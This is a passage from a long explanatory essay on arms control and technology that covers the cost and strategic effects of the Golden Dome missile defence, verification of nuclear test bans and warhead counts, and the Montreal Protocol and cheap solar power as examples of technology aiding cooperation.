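The American Physical Society panel judged that the capabilities of current American systems are low and will probably stay low for 15 years, even against North Korea, though it acknowledged that senior officials have said otherwise. Israel's Iron Dome is weak evidence to the contrary, because its reported success rate of 80 to 90 percent, cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, is for short-range rockets. A city can survive the conventional rockets that get through, but one nuclear warhead might kill a million people.

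### What the price estimates assume

Guetlein now puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over about ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon hasn't published its design, so the budget office priced a notional system that would do broadly what Trump ordered, with one layer of interceptors in space and three on the surface.

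Roughly 60 percent of the $1.2 trillion pays for 7,800 orbital interceptors, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes the report. Together they could engage ten missiles at once. Each would cost $22 million on average and last about five years before air drag brought it down, so the United States would have to launch some 30,000 over the two decades. The budget office's estimate of the number needed is optimistic, because Stein and his colleagues could reproduce it only by assuming that the system fires about 15 seconds after a missile launches, whereas the physicists allowed at least 45.

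*Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*, by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates the cost of six designs over 20 years (Harrison, 2025). The costs ranged from $252 billion, for a defence mainly against drones, cruise missiles and aircraft, to $3.6 trillion, for one that could engage salvos of hundreds of missiles. Even the most expensive design was not close to impenetrable. Harrison estimated that boost-phase defence needs roughly 1,000 orbital interceptors for each missile in a salvo, so a salvo of 250 missiles would require about 250,000 interceptors.

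Guetlein says of the outside estimates that "they're not estimating what I'm building", according to the Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary*. He may be right, since the budget office itself suggested that the real design could be smaller, or that other parts of the defence budget might pay for some of it. But in that case $185 billion does not buy what Trump described in May 2025, as Harrison's closest match to that description costs about 20 times as much.

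Supporters reply that SDI failed in an era of expensive rockets, and launch has become much cheaper since. Older studies assumed about $10,000 a pound, or $22,000 a kilogram, according to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). SpaceX now charges about $4,200 a kilogram, and the budget office assumed $500 for the next generation of rockets. At $500, launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer, so even free launch would hardly change the total.

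### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, set two conditions for a worthwhile missile defence in February 1985. It had to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be *cost-effective at the margin*, meaning that adding to the defence costs less than the attacker spends to defeat the addition. If a defence fails the second condition, the attacker can restore the threat for less than the defender spends to remove it. Like Hardin's explanation of tick-tack-toe, this one is specific, because it identifies the opponent's move that defeats the technology.

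The physicists estimated that 5,500 interceptors, enough to defend against ten Hwasong-15s with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to deploy. That is $10 billion to $18 billion per attacking missile. North Korea could add an eleventh missile for perhaps $20 million, so on these figures the defender spends 500 to 900 times as much as the attacker.

The panel used launch and hardware prices from 2012, so the ratio could be far too high, but the defender's break-even price does not depend on them. Each extra missile calls for about 550 interceptors, so the defender breaks even at $20 million ÷ 550, or about $36,000 for each interceptor in orbit. The panel expected an interceptor and its supporting satellite to weigh about 600 kilograms. At $500 a kilogram, launching them would cost $300,000, excluding hardware. Stein and colleagues used $1.3 million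 for the hardware, which they regard as an extreme low estimate.

An AI far more capable than human engineers might bring the price down, though an attacker with similar help could build cheaper missiles.

Ground-based defences need far fewer interceptors, usually two to four per missile instead of 1,000, according to Harrison. But the kill vehicle on one of the newer interceptors in Alaska and California, the part that hits the warhead, costs about $60 million in today's money. Two kill vehicles cost six times as much as the extra missile, and decoy balloons would add to the defender's costs.

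Advocates of Brilliant Pebbles claimed that it passed Nitze's test. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller calculated that it would be cost-effective at the margin against the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile. They assumed that 600 seconds would pass between launch and the separation of the last warhead. Stein and his colleagues used a space rocket built from the SS-18 to calculate that the missile burns for only about 245 to 264 seconds, and most missiles release many of their warheads soon after burnout. The physicist Richard Garwin replied to Canavan and Teller at the time that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for 100 seconds by making them about 5 percent heavier.

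The first condition is also hard to meet. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Teller worked, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles at a cost advantage of about 40 to 1.

### Why a defence that works can still provoke

Suppose engineers solve all these problems for a small attack, and state A builds a defence that reliably stops 40 missiles. Its rival, state B, has 400. If B fires them all, 360 get through, so the defence looks harmless to B.

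B's planners will look at a different case, in which A strikes first and destroys 95 percent of B's missiles, leaving 20. The prospect of 20 nuclear explosions would probably deter A if it had no defence, but if A can stop all 20, B has lost its second-strike capability. A may not be planning a first strike, but B can't be sure of that now or in ten years.

To get 20 missiles through a defence that can stop only 40, B needs 60 to survive an attack. At a 5 percent survival rate, that requires a force of 1,200, which gives B a reason to add 800 missiles to the 400 it has. B could instead hide its missiles better, so that 60 of the 400 survive. Or it could plan to fire as soon as its warning system reports an attack, which costs little but makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

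At a summit in New Jersey in 1967, Robert McNamara, President Johnson's defence secretary, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if the Soviet Union built defences, the United States would have to add missiles. Kosygin was indignant and, as McNamara later recalled, answered that defence was moral and offence was not.

Soviet leaders changed their minds within a few years. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side agreed to defend no more than two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. They deliberately left their populations exposed, so that neither would need more missiles to keep its ability to retaliate.

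The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat from rogue states. A 1999 US law still restricted national missile defence to limited attacks, but Congress removed the word "limited" in 2016. Some physicists observe that missile defence affects the arms race immediately, even though it gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect.

### How Russia and China have responded

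Russia's deployed missile arsenal kept shrinking for years after 2002, rather than growing quickly as the simplest prediction held. It shrank partly because of new treaties and partly because 44 American interceptors were no threat to it. Instead of adding missiles, Moscow worked on the quality of its weapons.

In the 1980s, Soviet scientists led by Yevgeny Velikhov proposed an "asymmetric response" to SDI. The Soviet Union would swamp the defence with extra warheads and cheap dummy missiles, shorten the burn time of its own missiles, and attack SDI's satellites with lasers, rockets and space mines. Chinese officials reportedly adopted the same approach.

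Several of these measures now exist. Russia designed the Topol-M missile to burn faster than its predecessor. In 2017 it tested a system that gives each warhead its own small rocket, so that one interceptor can't destroy them all after the booster burns out. President Vladimir Putin has suggested that Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile, could reach the United States over the South Pole, away from most American radars. He presented Sarmat in 2018 along with a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, both of which would bypass ballistic missile defences. He called these weapons a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty.

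Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in May 2025, but its effect on what they build is harder to determine. China was expanding its arsenal before Trump's order and has other reasons to do so, including a possible war over Taiwan. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, argued in 2025 that China was already investing heavily in these threats and that the US government has a duty to protect its citizens. If he is right that China would build them anyway, the United States would gain little from restraint. But the budget office pointed out that Russia and China could overwhelm its notional system with the forces they already have, and might still add more to be safe.

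Stein and his co-authors regard faster missiles and extra warheads as fairly benign, since they only restore the old balance. They worry more about attacks on satellites. Russia has deployed lasers to dazzle reconnaissance satellites, and American officials say it is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. American interceptors could add to the problem because anything that can ram a missile can also ram a satellite, and the physicists calculate that some could reach even the high orbits used by early-warning satellites. A country that can no longer see its enemy's launches during a crisis is more likely to fear that it is under attack.

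### The case for a limited shield

Some advocates have given up on stopping a full Russian attack and argue for a smaller system. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) describes three attacks that such a system would be meant to stop. North Korea might soon be able to fire 20 missiles. The crew of one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads without authorization. A single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads.

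The risk of an accidental launch is the best argument for missile defence. Deterrence can't prevent a launch that nobody decided on, and a president who could stop one missile would have less reason to retaliate. But stopping even one missile would be hard. Orbits that stay within 45° of the equator, like those in the physicists' estimates, would not cover Russia's present launch sites, and a midcourse defence would have to find up to ten warheads among any decoys. Lamb and Grego, who helped lead the American Physical Society study, doubt that current systems could do it.

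Nitze's test, which was meant for a race between superpowers, is also less decisive against North Korea. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, so the United States could spend more than North Korea on every exchange and still stay ahead, at least with ground-based interceptors. Harrison's ground-based design costs $406 billion, compared with $2.4 trillion for a space-based one that gives similar protection to American territory.

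A limited defence could also make nuclear threats harder to use. A government that wants to frighten Washington might fire two or three missiles and hope for concessions. If it had to fire 40 to get any through, it would be starting an all-out war, so the threat would be harder to believe.

Defences might also make smaller arsenals safer. If two countries each cut down to 50 missiles, each would worry that the other had hidden ten more. A defence that could stop ten would make the cheating pointless, which would ease the commitment problem. But it would also help a country that wanted to strike first, so both sides would need similar defences. Reagan offered to share SDI for this reason. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev dismissed the offer, saying that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment.

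The advocates' other political argument is that missile defence provides bargaining leverage, but the record is mixed. The Nixon administration defended its missile defence programme in Congress partly as a bargaining chip, then gave up most of it for the 1972 treaty. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their ballistic missiles, but the talks collapsed when Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand that SDI be confined to the laboratory for ten years.

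Gorbachev dropped that demand in early 1987, and in December the two leaders signed a treaty that banned their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. SDI may have helped persuade him to negotiate. But the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had argued in Moscow that February that SDI should not hold up a treaty, because the Soviet Union could defeat it at much lower cost.

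## Verifying a nuclear test ban and counting warheads

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 sent American inspectors to Soviet missile bases and Soviet inspectors to American ones. Checking that parties keep an agreement, whether by inspection or technical means, is called *verification*. It is a more modest job for technology than stopping missiles, because the instruments only have to show whether a government is complying. Wiesner and York had hoped science would help in this way. Verification has been tried longest in the effort to ban nuclear tests. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, first proposed a ban in 1954.

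### The experts' conference of 1958

Governments need tests to develop new kinds of warheads with confidence, so a ban would slow the arms race if everyone observed it. Neither Washington nor Moscow trusted the other to observe one. In 1958 they agreed to treat detecting tests as a technical question and let scientists answer it first. Experts from East and West met in Geneva that summer and left governments to decide whether a ban was desirable.

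According to Corden, who worked on arms control for the US government, they agreed on a system of radioactivity monitors and seismometers, some inside the monitored countries. They envisioned about 170 posts on land and thought the network would have a good chance of identifying underground explosions as small as five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

The agreement did not last long. The experts had relied heavily on one small underground test in Nevada, and new American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than they had expected. An explosion of a given size therefore looked like a smaller earthquake than they had assumed, and small earthquakes are much more common. In 1959 American physicists also described *decoupling*, which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock much less. A second meeting of experts that winter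 ended in open disagreement.

If instruments could not identify the cause of a tremor, inspectors would have to search the site for a test shaft or radioactive gas. In 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and on inspections of suspicious events. Soviet leaders regarded the inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the United States had cut its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven, partly because seismology had improved, while the Soviet Union offered two or three.

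The figures of seven and three inspections a year were political rather than scientific. President Kennedy needed a number that the Senate would accept, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, needed one that his colleagues would tolerate. If the instruments left 50 tremors a year unexplained and one of them was a secret test, seven random inspections would have a 14 percent chance of finding it, and three would have a 6 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would start with the most suspicious tremors.

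They avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes this as the Cold War's first major arms control treaty between East and West. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop weapons development. Twenty years later, *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban* (DeWitt, 1983) reported almost one explosion a week worldwide, most of them underground.

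### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, producing strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, and use arrival times at several stations to locate the event. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start far deeper than any country could bury a bomb.

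North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, shows how seismic monitoring works. The test had a magnitude of about 4.1 and a yield of less than a kiloton. More than 20 stations of an unfinished international network recorded it. The seismologists Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards studied the signals at a station in north-east China, about 370 kilometres away. At high frequencies, the compressional waves were much stronger relative to the shear waves than in earthquakes from the same region, which identified the event as an explosion.

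But the waves could not show that the explosion was nuclear, because a very large amount of conventional explosive would have produced similar ones. That evidence came two weeks later, when a station in northern Canada detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions release, and weather models traced it back to North Korea. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so only about 15 percent of the original gas was left by then.

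The network, called the International Monitoring System, also detects explosions in the oceans and the air. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs it, says the system can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. In February 2026 it had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

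A smaller test might still be detected. According to Corden, a 2012 study by the US National Academies found that a country testing in a cavity would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the risk of detection by open networks to 10 percent. If each test carried a separate 10 percent risk, the chance of being caught at least once would be 41 percent after five tests and 65 percent after ten. These figures may be too high, because a cavity that hid one test would probably hide the next.

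The difficulty of detecting the smallest tests also matters less than it might seem. The 2012 panel judged that Russia or China would need several tests of many kilotons before deploying new strategic weapons outside their past experience, and that other countries should be able to detect those tests. But the same study found that explosions of between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve some of its bomb designs, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

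### Where better detection helped

A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it stalled in the Senate because of arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. The arguments arose partly because the rock beneath the main Soviet test site absorbs less energy than the rock beneath Nevada, so a bomb of the same size produced a larger seismic signal at the Soviet site. Analysts who applied the Nevada scale overestimated Soviet yields and saw violations that had probably not happened.

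In 1988 each country let the other measure a test at its own site. The visitors lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which let them work out the yield without relying on distant seismometers. Negotiators then agreed on stricter monitoring, and in 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

Senators had a real doubt about verification, better measurement removed it, and the treaty entered into force, which is good evidence that verification disputes are not always excuses. The 1963 treaty also owed a lot to detection, since its limits matched what each side could check from a distance. But the cable experiment required a Soviet government willing to let American scientists into its test site, and Khrushchev's government probably would not have allowed that.

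The American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in 1961 that detection does not settle what happens next. The world knew about North Korea's first test within hours, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days, but North Korea tested five more times.

### A treaty that has not entered into force

By the 1990s the instruments were much better and the Cold War was over. Negotiations for a comprehensive ban ended in August 1996 without the consensus that the Conference on Disarmament requires, so the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty that September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes this as an unusual ending. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it.

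The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, well short of the 67 votes in favour that it needed. Some senators doubted that anyone could verify it, and they also doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without tests. Seismometers cannot resolve the second doubt, which supporters of testing still raise. One of them quotes a weapons laboratory's finding that many of the Polaris missile warheads deployed in the 1960s "would be duds".

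The 2012 study rebutted much of the Senate's case by finding that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing and could respond to secret cheating as well inside the treaty as outside it. Still, no president has brought the treaty back for a vote. Corden notes that as detection improved, people's standard for effective verification kept rising because they began to worry about ever smaller explosions. This is partly because the treaty bans all nuclear explosions, so even a tiny one is a violation. In the mid-1990s the US Defense Department favoured allowing tests of up to 500 tons, a limit close to what the network can detect today.

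Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. No failure of the monitoring network prompted the withdrawal. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing: those of Russia, the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Iran and Israel.

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?*, shows that American officials also disagreed about whether China and Russia had been testing. An admiral told Congress that neither had conducted a nuclear explosive test, while a leading senator said the CIA believed that both had.

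### A tremor in western China

In February 2026 the United States directly accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said China had used decoupling to hide its tests. A colleague added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

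The monitoring network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO said they were far below its 500-tonne level and that it couldn't confidently assess their cause from these data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that they were also more than 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, which fit an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

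Decoupling makes the claim hard to rule out. Liang reports that a cavity in hard rock can make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, so 200 tons would resemble 5 to 10 tons. But Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The testers would have to remove some 33,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention, and radioactive gas might still escape through cracks.

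Kitov also searched the network's data for signals resembling those of earlier events in the area, a method that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. He found 30 events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. Greater sensitivity therefore also turns up many more harmless tremors that someone has to explain, a problem the experts of 1958 faced with larger tremors.

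The treaty allows inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it is in force. Inspectors had no such right of access in 2020, partly because neither China nor the United States had ratified the treaty. Monitoring with sensors also depends on cooperation. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking access to data from seismic stations on its territory.

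Countries also disagree about what the treaty bans. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, says in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five oldest nuclear powers all understand it to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official during the negotiations, said at the symposium moderated by Trachtenberg that the treaty never defined "zero yield". He said the United States, Britain and France circulated their interpretation, and Russia and China did not reply. If Miller is right, detecting a tiny Russian test, even with a perfect sensor, would not settle whether Russia had broken the treaty.

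On 30 September 2026, the United States set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads. A week later, AsiaOne's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, CNN reports* (2026) said that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea China raised first. Visits could help with the 2020 dispute if they included Lop Nur.

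### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

New START, an arms reduction treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count the covered objects on its tip. The treaty did not limit the thousands of warheads in storage. A treaty that did would probably require each country to dismantle some of them in front of inspectors. The inspectors would need to confirm that the objects were real warheads and not dummies, but a detailed scan of a real warhead would reveal its design.

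One answer is a sealed device that scans the object and shows only a green or red light. But if the host country builds the device, the inspectors can't be sure the light isn't rigged, and if the inspectors build it, the host can't be sure it isn't storing the scan.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in the journal *Nature*. They borrowed the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof* from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

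1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead at random from a deployed missile, where the host is unlikely to have put a dummy.
2. The host secretly preloads two identical sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the warhead's image.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they are checking.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and the inspectors read the totals.

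Suppose a real warhead lets about 400 neutrons reach one detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The host preloads about 600, so a real warhead gives a reading of about 1,000. The host does the same for every detector, so the inspectors see a uniform image that reveals nothing about the design. A dummy that lets 700 neutrons through would give 1,300. Random variation is only about 32 either way, so the difference would be obvious.

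The host could try to cheat by preloading one set with 300 to suit the dummy. But half the time the inspectors would put that set behind the reference warhead, where it would read 700. After five such rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 32. The proposed detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel and have no electronics that either side could tamper with.

A Princeton team tested the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, which are much simpler than warheads. If it works on real warheads, it solves the problem of private information unusually well, because the host proves one fact and keeps the rest secret. But it cannot find hidden warheads or stop a country from making more.

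Some engineers have tried to make the last of these harder by designing "proliferation-resistant" reactors and fuel plants. Acton (2009), in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology*, used Hardin's argument against them, writing that efforts to stop proliferation have to address a government's intentions as well as the science. On this view, no reactor design can prevent proliferation by the state that owns the reactor. Even if the design makes it hard to extract plutonium from used fuel, the state can build a secret plant, as it could with Weinberg's spoiled fuel.

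North Korea did not need secrecy to obtain plutonium. International inspectors monitored its spent reactor fuel until December 2002, when the government expelled them. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and extracted the plutonium. A proliferation-resistant design might have slowed this down, and a delay is useful if other governments act during it. They had nearly four years before North Korea's first nuclear test and did not reach a lasting agreement.

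### After New START

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and no longer let inspectors in, even though their methods still worked.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wants the next agreement to include China. China has refused three-way reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

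The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no steps to limit their arsenals. That morning Trump had said on television that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 of his. Better verification would not resolve this dispute over who should give up how much. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) identifies one possible opening in Xi's decision not to repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

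The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to talk about renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). Washington and Moscow can still count each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but neither can now send inspectors to check how many warheads each missile carries.

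## Ozone, cheap solar power and solar geoengineering

In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators and spray cans used these gases, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

No government released CFCs to hurt a rival. The main obstacle in the Montreal negotiations was free riding, not fear of attack. There was also no adversary to counter new technology, as a state might counter missile defenses by building decoys.

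### What existed before the Montreal Protocol

Some people say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because chemists already had substitutes for CFCs, so the treaty cost little. Others say the treaty came first and made companies develop the substitutes. The first account implies that governments should wait for better technology before making climate commitments, whereas the second implies that companies won't develop that technology until governments commit.

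The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that breaks down ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978. This was easy because a hand pump does much the same job as an aerosol, but refrigerators and air conditioners needed a new chemical.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) explains that the possible substitutes for CFCs were molecules with a similar structure but with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine, and that chemists had known of such compounds in theory for decades. Manufacturers began testing some in the 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that governments would regulate.

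British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said in a September 1986 statement that it had identified compounds in 1980 that were safe for the environment and could replace CFCs in some uses. It already made one of them in large quantities, but neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise the others. The company thought that, with the right incentives, it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years, after toxicity tests, new factories and redesigned equipment.

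DuPont now supported a treaty limiting CFCs, and it had commercial reasons to do so. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, found that CFCs had become a low-margin business, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, since the coolant was a small part of the price. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

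Events after the treaty make a breakthrough unlikely. In March 1988 DuPont was optimistic about a chlorine-free compound called 134a, but it and its rival Allied-Signal still expected at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. By the end of 1989 DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for refrigerants of this type, and the company introduced its first blends in 1991 (ACHR News, *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*).

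Dugoua tested the two readings by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes. She compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and not increasing before 1987, but afterwards they rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group. When she instead used a weighted mix of the other chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, the increase was only 135 percent.

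Patents climbed steadily after the treaty. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable, patents should have jumped at once and then fallen back. Patent counts are a rough measure, because some of these patents were for medicines rather than refrigeration. But the timing agrees with what DuPont said in 1986, before anyone knew whether there would be a treaty.

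So each reading is partly right. The molecules existed, and at least one was in mass production. But most uses still lacked a tested, affordable product, and there was no reason to develop one until the treaty. The treaty also dealt with free riding by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatening to ban imports of goods made with CFCs.

The 1987 treaty required only a 50 percent cut by 1998, which industry thought it could manage. As substitutes became cheaper and more certain, governments tightened the treaty through amendments in 1990 and 1992, which led to a complete ban. Dugoua argues that this sequence also answers the game-theory objection that countries sign only treaties requiring little more than they would have done anyway. A modest treaty can lower the cost of complying with a stricter one, as long as it is binding enough for companies to invest.

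### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty worked. Within a decade, production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent. The last full international assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

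The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, still considers the recovery on track. Its scientists estimate that the same weather could have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had been as abundant as they were in 2000.

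Part of the remaining problem is a treaty exemption that lets companies use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw material for plastics, non-stick coatings and CFC substitutes. Negotiators allowed this because they believed that only 0.5 percent would leak, but atmospheric measurements now suggest that 3.6 percent does. Winn (2026), in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, reports a calculation that leaks at this rate would delay recovery from 2066 to 2073.

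The substitutes also caused a new problem, as Weinberg had warned technological fixes tend to do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the chlorine-free replacements, do not deplete ozone but are very powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to reduce HFCs. This should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments already had a treaty, annual meetings and a network of instruments to help them deal with the problem.

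### Solar panels and the price of cooperating

Climate change is a harder free-riding problem than ozone depletion because fossil fuels are worth far more to the world economy than CFCs were. Cheap clean energy can weaken the incentive to free-ride even without a treaty.

Suppose a country can replace a coal plant with solar panels and batteries at an extra cost of 1, and that this prevents climate damage worth 2, spread evenly over ten countries. The country would pay 1 for a benefit of 0.2, so it leaves the job to others. If the extra cost falls to 0.1, the country builds the solar plant out of self-interest. Clean power can therefore still cost more than coal, as long as the difference is less than 0.2.

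Prices have fallen this far in many places. A solar panel cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and around 10 cents by the end of 2024. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 4 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 percent less than in 2010. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by more than 90 percent between 2010 and 2025, to $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage, according to an annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF. Cheap batteries let people use daytime solar power in the evening.

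Countries installed about 510 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, bringing the world total to nearly 2,400 gigawatts, according to IRENA. China built more than half of the new capacity. BloombergNEF, which counts capacity differently and gets higher totals, forecast a slight dip in installations in 2026, mostly because China had changed how it pays for solar power.

Solar power can spread through self-interest, as it did in Pakistan. In 2024 the country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels, a large amount for a poor country. No climate agreement required the purchases, and most of the buyers were households, farms and factories that wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power.

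But politics played a large part in the price fall. The price of panels has historically dropped by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubled, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth. Germany created much of the demand for the early, expensive panels by guaranteeing high prices for solar power from 2000, and Chinese governments later helped companies build enormous factories. As with CFC substitutes, a known technology became cheap after governments gave companies a reason to produce it, but for solar power a few governments could do this without a treaty.

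### Why emissions haven't fallen

Greenhouse gas emissions are growing more slowly but are not yet clearly falling. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the figures from this year's emissions gap report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Average growth was 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and has been 0.8 percent a year since 2016.

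UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then declines.

| Year | Cut needed for UNEP's best scenario | Cut if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

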